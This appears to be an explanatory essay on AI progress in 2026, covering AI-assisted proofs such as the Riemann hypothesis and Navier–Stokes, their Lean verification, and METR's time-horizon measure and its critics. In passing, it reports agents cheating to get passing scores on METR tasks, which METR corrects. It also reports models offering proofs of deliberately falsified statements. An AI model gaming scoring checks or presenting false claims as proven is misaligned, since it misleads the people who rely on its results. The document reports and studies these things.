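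Olympiad problems are also guaranteed to have a proof that a student can find in hours, while a research problem may take years and may be false as stated. *Beyond Benchmarks* tested how models handle false statements by altering results from recent papers to make them false, then asking models to prove them. A model passed if it identified the statement as false or said that it couldn't prove it. GPT-5.4, which had scored 95% on the 2026 USAMO, passed 38% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 16%. GPT-5.5 did much better, at 72%, but it still offered proofs of more than a quarter of the false statements.

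## Open mathematical problems solved in 2026 and how the reasoning was organised

An olympiad problem has a proof that a student can find in a few hours. During 2026, AI systems also proved theorems that had resisted mathematicians for decades, and some of those proofs were enormous. That sounds like direct evidence of long serial reasoning, but people who call a proof "long" may mean any of four things:

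- the length of the finished text, in pages or lines
- its serial depth, the longest chain of dependent steps
- the length of the search that found it
- the number of people or AI agents who searched at the same time

These can be very different for the same theorem. In 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not a prime number by doing one multiplication on a blackboard:

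193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

Cole is said to have spent three years of Sundays finding the two factors, but the finished proof takes one line. By contrast, a proof that checks 1,000 unrelated cases at a page each runs to 1,000 pages, but its serial depth is only about a page because no case needs the result of another. The evidence that a model can reason serially for long is therefore a deep proof, or a long search in which each attempt builds on what went wrong in the last one, rather than a long text or a large number of agents.

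### From easy Erdős problems to famous conjectures

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left at least a thousand open problems, some famous and others that had attracted hardly any attention. 聯合新聞網's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！人類數學家最終堡壘已被攻克？* (2025) describes two that AI helped with in late 2025. One was Problem 367, for which the mathematician Wouter van Doorn had an idea for a disproof that relied on one identity about remainders. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at UCLA, gave the identity to Google's Gemini Deep Think, which proved it in ten minutes. Tao rewrote the result as a readable proof, and Boris Alexeev then used Harmonic's Aristotle system to translate it into Lean in two or three hours. Together they disproved the second part of the problem. People supplied the plan and carried the result of each step to the next.

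A few days later, Harmonic announced that Aristotle had solved Problem 124 by itself and written the proof in Lean. The problem had been open for nearly 30 years, but Aristotle had solved a weaker version of it. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, called the solution fairly short and easy, and thought it might have been in the training data. Tao described such problems as the lowest-hanging fruit. A problem can stay open for decades because few people have worked on it, as well as because it is hard.

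In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set a fairer test called First Proof. They published ten questions from their own unpublished research and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. They had already proved each answer in roughly five pages or less, so the test measured research-level knowledge more than the ability to sustain a long argument. OpenAI thought about five of its model's ten proofs were probably correct. Its staff had suggested strategies to the model and, for some problems, picked the best of several attempts. Google DeepMind's Aletheia worked without human help, and most of the experts consulted judged six of its proofs correct.

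FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When the benchmark came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Only final answers are graded, so the scores don't show whether the arguments are complete, but the rise is far too large to come from guessing alone.

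In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the first fairly famous problem to be solved by a language model, according to Understanding AI. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. With sides of length 1, the corners of a square give four such pairs, while those of two equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that for large n the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than n.

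Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Riemann proof, used the company's Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns rules, made of polynomials, that move every point in space to a new position. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches or squeezes space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial rule can move every point back. One counterexample refutes this, and a reader can check it by calculating the determinant and showing, for instance, that two different points land in the same place. Other mathematicians checked the arithmetic over the following days, according to *Levent Alpöge ne yaptı?* (2026). A counterexample can have a short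 proof even if finding it took a huge search, as with Cole's multiplication.

In October, OpenAI released 706 results at once. Understanding AI reports that mathematicians now call this "The Drop", and Alpöge described it as the most significant moment in the history of mathematics. The number shows how many different kinds of problem the company's systems could solve, but it is little evidence of serial depth, because 706 separate proofs with 50 dependent steps each still have a serial depth of only 50 steps.

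### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the flow of a liquid or gas changes over time. Nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call "blowup". At that point, the equations would no longer describe a real fluid. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million award. The official problem statement allows an example of blowup to include a smooth outside force pushing the fluid, so a solver can design the force as well as the starting flow.

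OpenAI began its attempt on September 1, 2026, amid rumours that Anthropic was about to solve a Millennium Prize problem. It used a powerful model and millions of dollars' worth of computing on a group of mathematical problems, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. A week later it published a proof that the equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. OpenAI reported that about 10,000 agents working together had solved the problem in 88 hours. Mynet's *Türk matematikçi Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyurdu* repeats these figures.

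If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent. The longest chain of dependent reasoning in the search could still last no more than 88 hours, which is about 32 million tokens at an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second. The real chain was probably much shorter, but even this upper limit is one ten-thousandth of what all the agents could write in that time.

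Parallel agents can speed up the search for a serial argument because they can work on the parts of a proof out of order, which is impossible with repeated squaring. One agent can assume a plausible intermediate result and work out what follows from it while another agent tries to prove it. In Lean, the placeholder `sorry` stands in for the missing proof. The finished argument is as serial as before, even though the agents did much of the work at the same time. It is hard to guess intermediate results that are both true and useful, and if a guess is false, all the work that depends on it may be wasted.

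The 88 hours also exclude earlier human work on the problem. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent about a year on it with Alpöge, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Progress was slow for most of that time. They began with simpler equations and proved blowup with a smooth force for fluid seeping through a porous material. In mid-August they did the same for the Boussinesq equations, which add buoyancy, and for the Euler equations, which leave out friction. OpenAI's announcement cited the pair's work, and the two sides dispute the credit for what followed.

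On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge published a proof that blowup can happen without an outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes a 79-page paper in which a fluid starts out calm and reaches infinite speed. The argument also relies on a numerical certificate, a file of calculations that the pair had not released when the paper came out. Tao's account of the result that month reports a version that a computer can check. Two specialists working with several models produced this proof over many months, while thousands of agents produced OpenAI's in less than four days. Neither team tried its method on the other's problem, so the two cases can't show which method works better.

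### The Riemann hypothesis and the August search

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts out as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s is a complex number, whose real and imaginary parts are like the two coordinates of a point on a map. Mathematicians extend the function to values of s where the sum has no finite total. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has a real part of 1/2, which would put them all on one vertical line.

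The zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Up to a trillion, the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes, and Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives the error as just 38,262. Anyone can find this error by counting, but no count can limit the error for numbers of every size. In 1976, Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x is always below

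√x × ln x / 8π

for all x from 2,657 upwards. For a trillion, this gives about 1.1 million.

Anthropic had already used Claude on part of the Riemann hypothesis in August. An unreleased version proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's non-trivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. Two of the company's mathematicians studied and validated the argument, and Claude also wrote a formal proof of it. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

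Anthropic's search on the Riemann hypothesis is useful evidence because the company disclosed how it worked. A coordinating agent briefed sub-agents over 54 hours. Anthropic published the records, which list many lines of attack with short verdicts such as "no-go". *Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens* gives the totals as 31 million tokens, about 60 sub-agents and about 650 failed ideas, for a paper of about 35 pages. If a page holds 1,000 tokens, the system wrote almost 900 tokens for every token in the paper. The average per sub-agent is about half a million tokens. Most of the effort therefore went into many parallel attempts, although the coordinator could use early failures to decide what to try next.

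In the same month, Claude did more serial work when it translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Andrew Wiles completed that proof in the 1990s with help from Richard Taylor, and it rests on a long series of earlier theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the translation took about eleven days. The result uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no `sorry`. Human mathematicians had already found the main ideas, but Claude had to fit a very large number of dependent results together without leaving a gap, so the run is good evidence about long chains of reasoning in particular.

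### What Alpöge steered and what Claude supplied

Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. His four-page note includes a timeline that Claude compiled, and Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) summarises the main stages. With the events that followed, the sequence in 2026 runs:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 6 | Serious work begins with the "Stepanov determinant" |
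| October 20 | Alpöge and Claude try various methods, including ones based on the distribution of primes |
| November 15 | A combination of several techniques brings the breakthrough |
| November 16 | The timeline's last entry reads "GRH", for generalized Riemann hypothesis |
| November 20 | Alpöge publishes the note and the Lean files |
| November 21 | The Lean and Mathlib communities certify the proof |
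| November 25 | Anthropic staff publish a version with 76,000 lines |

The first entry refers to a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. He counted the points on a curve when all arithmetic is done with remainders. To do this, he constructed a polynomial that equals zero many times over at each point, just as (x − 3)² equals zero twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree 100 can have at most 100 zeros, counted with repeats. If such a polynomial has ten zeros at every point of the curve, the curve has at most ten points.

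Stepanov used derivatives to count repeated zeros, but whole numbers have nothing that works the same way. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge got around this problem with a series of linked transformations, while Claude determined how many the proof needed. The transformations are theta lifts, each of which turns a highly symmetric function into another function with different symmetries. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested a chain of length √X, where X is the size of the sum over primes that the proof has to bound. Alpöge expected this step to astonish other mathematicians.

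Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has explained the core of the argument in 15 steps. As Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises it, the proof constructs objects that are divisible many times over, which conflicts with a limit on their size. For example, a nonzero whole number that can be divided by 2 twenty times must be at least 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. If the number can also be proved to be smaller than a million, it can't exist. In the real proof, this kind of conflict leads to the exponent 1/2 in the Riemann hypothesis.

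For X equal to a trillion, the chain has about a million theta lifts, but this doesn't mean Claude reasoned through a million steps. The proof covers every X, so it has to handle chains of any length in one general argument, just as a proof by induction covers infinitely many numbers in a few lines.

Alpöge steered the work towards a setting he understood, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Hindustan Times reports that Claude was clearly not working autonomously, but that Alpöge hasn't revealed his prompts or how much computing he used. The search took about six weeks of calendar time, but the number of agents is not known. People outside the company also can't tell how often Alpöge ruled out an approach or suggested another.

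Alpöge's direction may have mattered a good deal. Anthropic's list of abandoned ideas from August includes a "theta tower", marked "no escape". A theta tower is also a series of theta lifts, though the August agents seem to have used it for a different purpose. The main ingredient was therefore already within Claude's reach three months earlier, but nobody had connected it with Stepanov's argument. Claude may also have improved in the meantime, so this doesn't show how much difference Alpöge made. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a *New York Times* quotation repeated in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

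### Checking and shortening 17 million lines

The published proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. No person could read it all, but a person can read the statement that it proves. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
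```

The definition requires the real part of s to be 1/2 for every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero. It excludes the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the point s = 1, where the function has no true value.

Since this definition predates the proof, Alpöge and Claude couldn't have adjusted it to make the task easier. Two independent comparison tools confirmed that the proof's final statement matches it exactly, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Dozens of people also compiled the files without finding an error.

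The Lean and Mathlib communities said in a joint statement that they had "full confidence" in the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes their method. They ran several independent checkers in addition to Lean's own kernel. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. They ran the checks on an exported copy that contained only the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a fault in one checker is unlikely to appear in another written by different people in a different programming language.

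Andrew Sutherland of MIT looked for hidden assumptions and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The checker nanoda accepted the whole proof in just under 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in a little over three. Rubinstein repeated the compilation and the axiom check separately. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports that in his run nanoda validated 1,484,729 declarations, which are the individual definitions and theorems that make up a Lean proof.

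The proof also establishes the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to the zeta function and describe, for example, how evenly primes are spread among the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. The proof doesn't cover the many other functions for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on November 22, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance.

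The original length was a poor guide to the difficulty of the argument. Five days later, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same five main theorems with less than half a percent of the text. It also passed independent checks. The team released a more readable version of about 300,000 lines as well. In ordinary mathematical language, one account runs to 1,687 pages and another, by Bartosz Naskręcki, to 1,155. Alpöge had mentioned a draft of more than 250,000 pages, but he later called that number a joke and admitted that the Lean files contained a lot of rubbish, according to Head Topics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*.

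These lengths don't measure the proof's serial depth. Each Lean file names the files it relies on, so a program could find the longest path through them. In the short version, no chain of dependent lines can be longer than 76,000, excluding what it takes from Mathlib. That limit depends on what counts as a step, since a single command such as `ring` may stand for many small operations, while each of Rubinstein's 15 steps covers a lot of mathematics. At any reasonable level of detail, though, the proof has far more than the four consecutive steps that Harth allowed the models of early 2025.

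Lean made a proof of this length possible. Because Lean rejects every invalid step, the model can fail many times on the same file and continue once it has a version that works. Without a checker, if an error in any file would ruin the proof, the model would need a 99.9996% chance of getting each file right to have an even chance of completing all 175,187 correctly. The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence that a model with a checker can extend a correct argument almost indefinitely, but much weaker evidence about how often the model gets a step right without a checker.

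### Whether the proofs needed a new idea

A long chain of correct reasoning can consist entirely of familiar steps. Harth thought language models were worst at his type C reasoning, the forming of new concepts, and many mathematicians had assumed that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require it. Tao said in March 2026 that people prized such problems because a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before.

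OpenAI's proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, came out on October 6. It shows that the zeros stay a fixed distance away from the edge of the region where they could lie, but does not show that they lie on the central line. OpenAI published a 199-page paper written by its AI so mathematicians could study the method. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford found many ideas in it that people had tried before but had never managed to combine. At first glance, he thought the Riemann proof used "completely different ingredients", he told Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*).

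James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, thought it too early to say how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much came from existing techniques. Rubinstein's later explanation gives some indication. It connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions. Mathematicians had long studied all of these, and Stepanov's method is more than half a century old, but the way the proof combines them looks new. That would meet the second of Tao's two conditions, a new connection, without necessarily meeting the first. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile compared the result to the Rosetta Stone because he expected it to complete partly understood links between branches of mathematics.

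Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the Riemann hypothesis, doubted that any human had been close to finding this argument but expected simpler ones to exist, according to NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026). Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, may have been close to a different proof after almost 12 years of work without AI. His unfinished draft of about 900 pages became public on the same day as Alpöge's files. Brian Conrad of Stanford University, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considered the draft credible and saw no major gaps. If Masullo's proof holds up, a human working alone also sustained an argument long enough to settle the question, though over years instead of weeks.

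Several mathematicians objected that a proof without an explanation misses the purpose of their subject. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about why something is true and that Alpöge's files don't explain this at all. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled", and Conrad thought it outrageous to publish a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Others were more welcoming. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* also quotes Maynard, who thought the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understood it.

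Mathematicians had complained about poor explanation before the Riemann proof. In August, Alpöge announced that a six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, and posted a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude. Quanta Magazine reports that Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford called the paper "so poorly written". In September, 25 Fields medalists, including Tao, published a statement titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but argued that solutions are only a proxy for understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics when they treat famous problems as benchmarks.

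Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the Riemann proof, described mathematicians as knowing that the proof was correct without knowing what it was. The two long written accounts should help them understand it, but AI did much of the writing and nobody has fully reviewed them. The usual test of a new concept is whether other people can apply it elsewhere. On November 29, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of some other number systems. Its Lean proof assumes three outside theorems, and someone still has to confirm that the Lean versions match the published ones.

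## Task length in human hours as a measure of progress

Alpöge and Claude's proof is hard to place on a trend line because nobody knows how many hours a person would have needed for it. Most arguments about AI timelines rely instead on ordinary tasks that people can finish while someone times them. The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Researchers and Wall Street investors both study its chart of time horizons closely, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

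### How METR calculates a time horizon

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. One long task, with 3,000 words of instructions, is to write code that processes payments from different time zones and currencies without handling any payment twice. Human experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes, according to *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis.

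To measure how long a task takes humans, METR pays skilled professionals to complete it as quickly as they can, typically with about four attempts per task. It excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. If two people took 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours.

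An AI agent then gets the same instructions and tries each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff also look for runs in which the agent got a passing score by cheating, and correct those scores.

Next, METR fits a curve to the results. Let p be the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people t hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as:

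ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. The formula uses the logarithm of t, so every doubling of human time divides the odds by the same number.

Here are invented results for an agent that tried three tasks of each length, six times each:

| Human time | Successful runs | Success rate | Odds of success |
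|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 of 18 | 89% | 8 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 12 of 18 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 6 of 18 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 16 hours | 2 of 18 | 11% | 1 to 8 |

The odds fall by a factor of four each time the human time quadruples, so they halve each time it doubles. This makes α and β both equal to ln 2, or about 0.69. The curve crosses 50% (even odds) at 2 hours and 80% (odds of 4 to 1) at 30 minutes, so these are the agent's 50% and 80% time horizons.

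A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A time horizon also depends more on which tasks a model can do than on luck in a particular run. METR first put GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across many models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome, compared with the 60% expected if the runs were independent.

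### The record from March 2025 to November 2026

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. METR announced the paper in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which suggested that agents often had the skills for single steps but struggled to string many actions together.

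In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take humans at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. For models released since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161. For those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Most of this change came from the choice of tasks. The estimated time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, although the models were the same.

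Claude Opus 4.6 came out the following month, and METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, twice the estimate for the model that had led two months earlier. The interval around the new estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quoted David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

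On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It replaced its task suite on November 20, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that call for judgement, on which models did worse than people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that their time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

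| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
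| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours | Too close to the suite's limit to be reliable |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 40 hours | New suite, so only roughly comparable |

The first five rows use the Time Horizon 1.1 estimates, and the last counts a working week as 40 hours. Each interval covers the uncertainty from having a limited set of tasks. Because the models tried mostly the same tasks, comparisons between them are somewhat more certain than the intervals suggest.

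### Human time and serial depth

METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they contain many separate parts. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could each solve one. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

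A task that is hard to divide completely can still contain a lot of parallel work. Suppose a programmer spends ten minutes on each of 57 unrelated functions, then half an hour joining them together. The task takes ten hours, but its longest chain of dependent work lasts only 40 minutes. A proof that takes a mathematician one hour, and in which every line depends on the one before, has a longer chain.

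The time a person takes to do a task also includes reading documentation, typing and fixing small mistakes. Agents look things up less than people do, and they often write a program in one go where a person would need many corrections. They may therefore need few dependent steps for a task that takes a person all day.

In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between length and depth in tasks where an agent types commands into a computer terminal. In each turn, the agent can send a batch of commands before it reads the results. They define a task's work as the number of operations it needs when the solver already knows the state of the computer. Its depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before it can choose the next commands.

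The researchers sampled 734 tasks from six existing collections. To estimate each task's depth, they told agents that they had only 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns, stopped them at that limit, and recorded the lowest limit at which either of two models succeeded. Of the AI-generated tasks that the models could solve, 94% needed no more than three turns. In many of them, the agent sent every command in its first turn and never read any output. Depth still helped predict which tasks models would fail, even after the researchers controlled for the amount of work.

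They then built 105 deeper tasks by having an AI agent work with real software and look for places where the usual method fails. Later parts of each task depend on the model being tested having found and fixed the earlier problems. None of six current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed half of these tasks.

The audit didn't include METR's suite, and the researchers counted exchanges with a computer, not steps of reasoning. A model can write a long chain of thought within a single exchange. But the audit's results show that a collection of seemingly long tasks may contain very few long chains of dependent actions, so a rising time horizon is only indirect evidence of better serial reasoning.

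### Mathematics, software and other work

Kwa's note reports that when METR applied its method to other fields, time horizons for mathematics problems with known solutions were fairly similar to those for software. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models had trouble seeing what was on it. The note gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

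METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, so those fields could also reach software's current level. A field that is behind by a factor of 40 to 100 needs 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which would take about 19 to 24 months at software's recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. Progress that fast is far from certain in fields where developers can't easily give models automatically scored practice.

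In some fields, the time a task takes a human hardly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR found this for questions about videos. OpenAI found that success on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, didn't depend on a job's price, even though the price should roughly reflect the hours it takes. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a broad study of economically useful tasks in which human time was a poor predictor. When this happens, the fitted curve is nearly flat, so a small change in success rates can move the 50% point by hours.

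### Criticisms of the measure

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace office workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program scores every METR task, none involves dealing with other people or agents, and few punish mistakes or require the solver to use a limited resource sparingly.

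METR largely agrees. It warns that AI with an eight-hour time horizon couldn't automate all jobs, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Their results also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program. METR's human testers start with little background knowledge, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work by a new employee than by someone who knows the project. Kwa defends the narrower claim that the measure gives a good estimate of how fast AI is improving at software and research tasks. Company records of real work suggest much shorter time horizons, which supports Witkin's warning about the level but doesn't by itself refute Kwa's claim about the rate of improvement.

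Another objection is that developers train their models on this kind of task. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post by shash42, pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models of the time. Many of these were cybersecurity challenges or machine learning exercises, which OpenAI openly targeted in training. One or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's time horizon. METR has since added tasks, but Kwa concedes that the wider problem is hard to fix, because developers can train a model on anything a program can grade. To avoid overestimating performance on real work, METR would need to build more realistic tasks than the companies use for training.

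#### Too few human measurements

Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. Its testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. For 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead. It timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

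Kwa replies that such errors hardly affect the long-run trend. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If METR had judged the longest tasks to be twice as long as they were, it would have counted 13 doublings instead of 12, and the true doubling time would be about 8% longer.

This is a good defence of the trend since 2019 but a weaker one of the recent acceleration. The time horizon doubled only 2.4 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, so the same mistake would account for about two-fifths of the apparent progress. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with the point that errors on long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

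#### A coin-toss standard of success

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, Marcus objects that 50% success is a low and arbitrary bar. He thinks reliability is the main weakness of current AI and that a chart of 50% success doesn't address it. The time horizon is much shorter even at 80% success. Ramez Naam puts it at 4 hours for Mythos Preview in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

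METR answers that the 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher reliability. But Kwa notes that the two horizons aren't fully independent. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the results on easy and hard tasks separately. Better results on very long tasks can even lower a model's 80% time horizon by flattening the curve.

The problem is worse at 99%. For the invented agent above, the curve gives a 99% time horizon of about 73 seconds, although the agent never tried a task shorter than 15 minutes. Kwa estimates that actually measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in every range of lengths, with almost no faulty tasks. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of design mistakes, even a perfect model would score 98%, and every model's 99% time horizon would come out as zero. Kwa agrees with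 Marcus that some work isn't worth automating below a success rate of about 98%. We can't use the time horizon to determine how soon AI will be able to do such work.

#### Running out of hard tasks

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models had nearly saturated even the expanded suite. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as ones it usually completes. If a model succeeds at most of the 16-hour tasks and the suite has few longer ones, the curve crosses 50% beyond the data, so its assumed shape largely determines the estimate. Before Claude Opus 5.5's release in September, METR tested it on five chosen tasks, including one that measures how quickly an agent can train a small language model on a limited budget.

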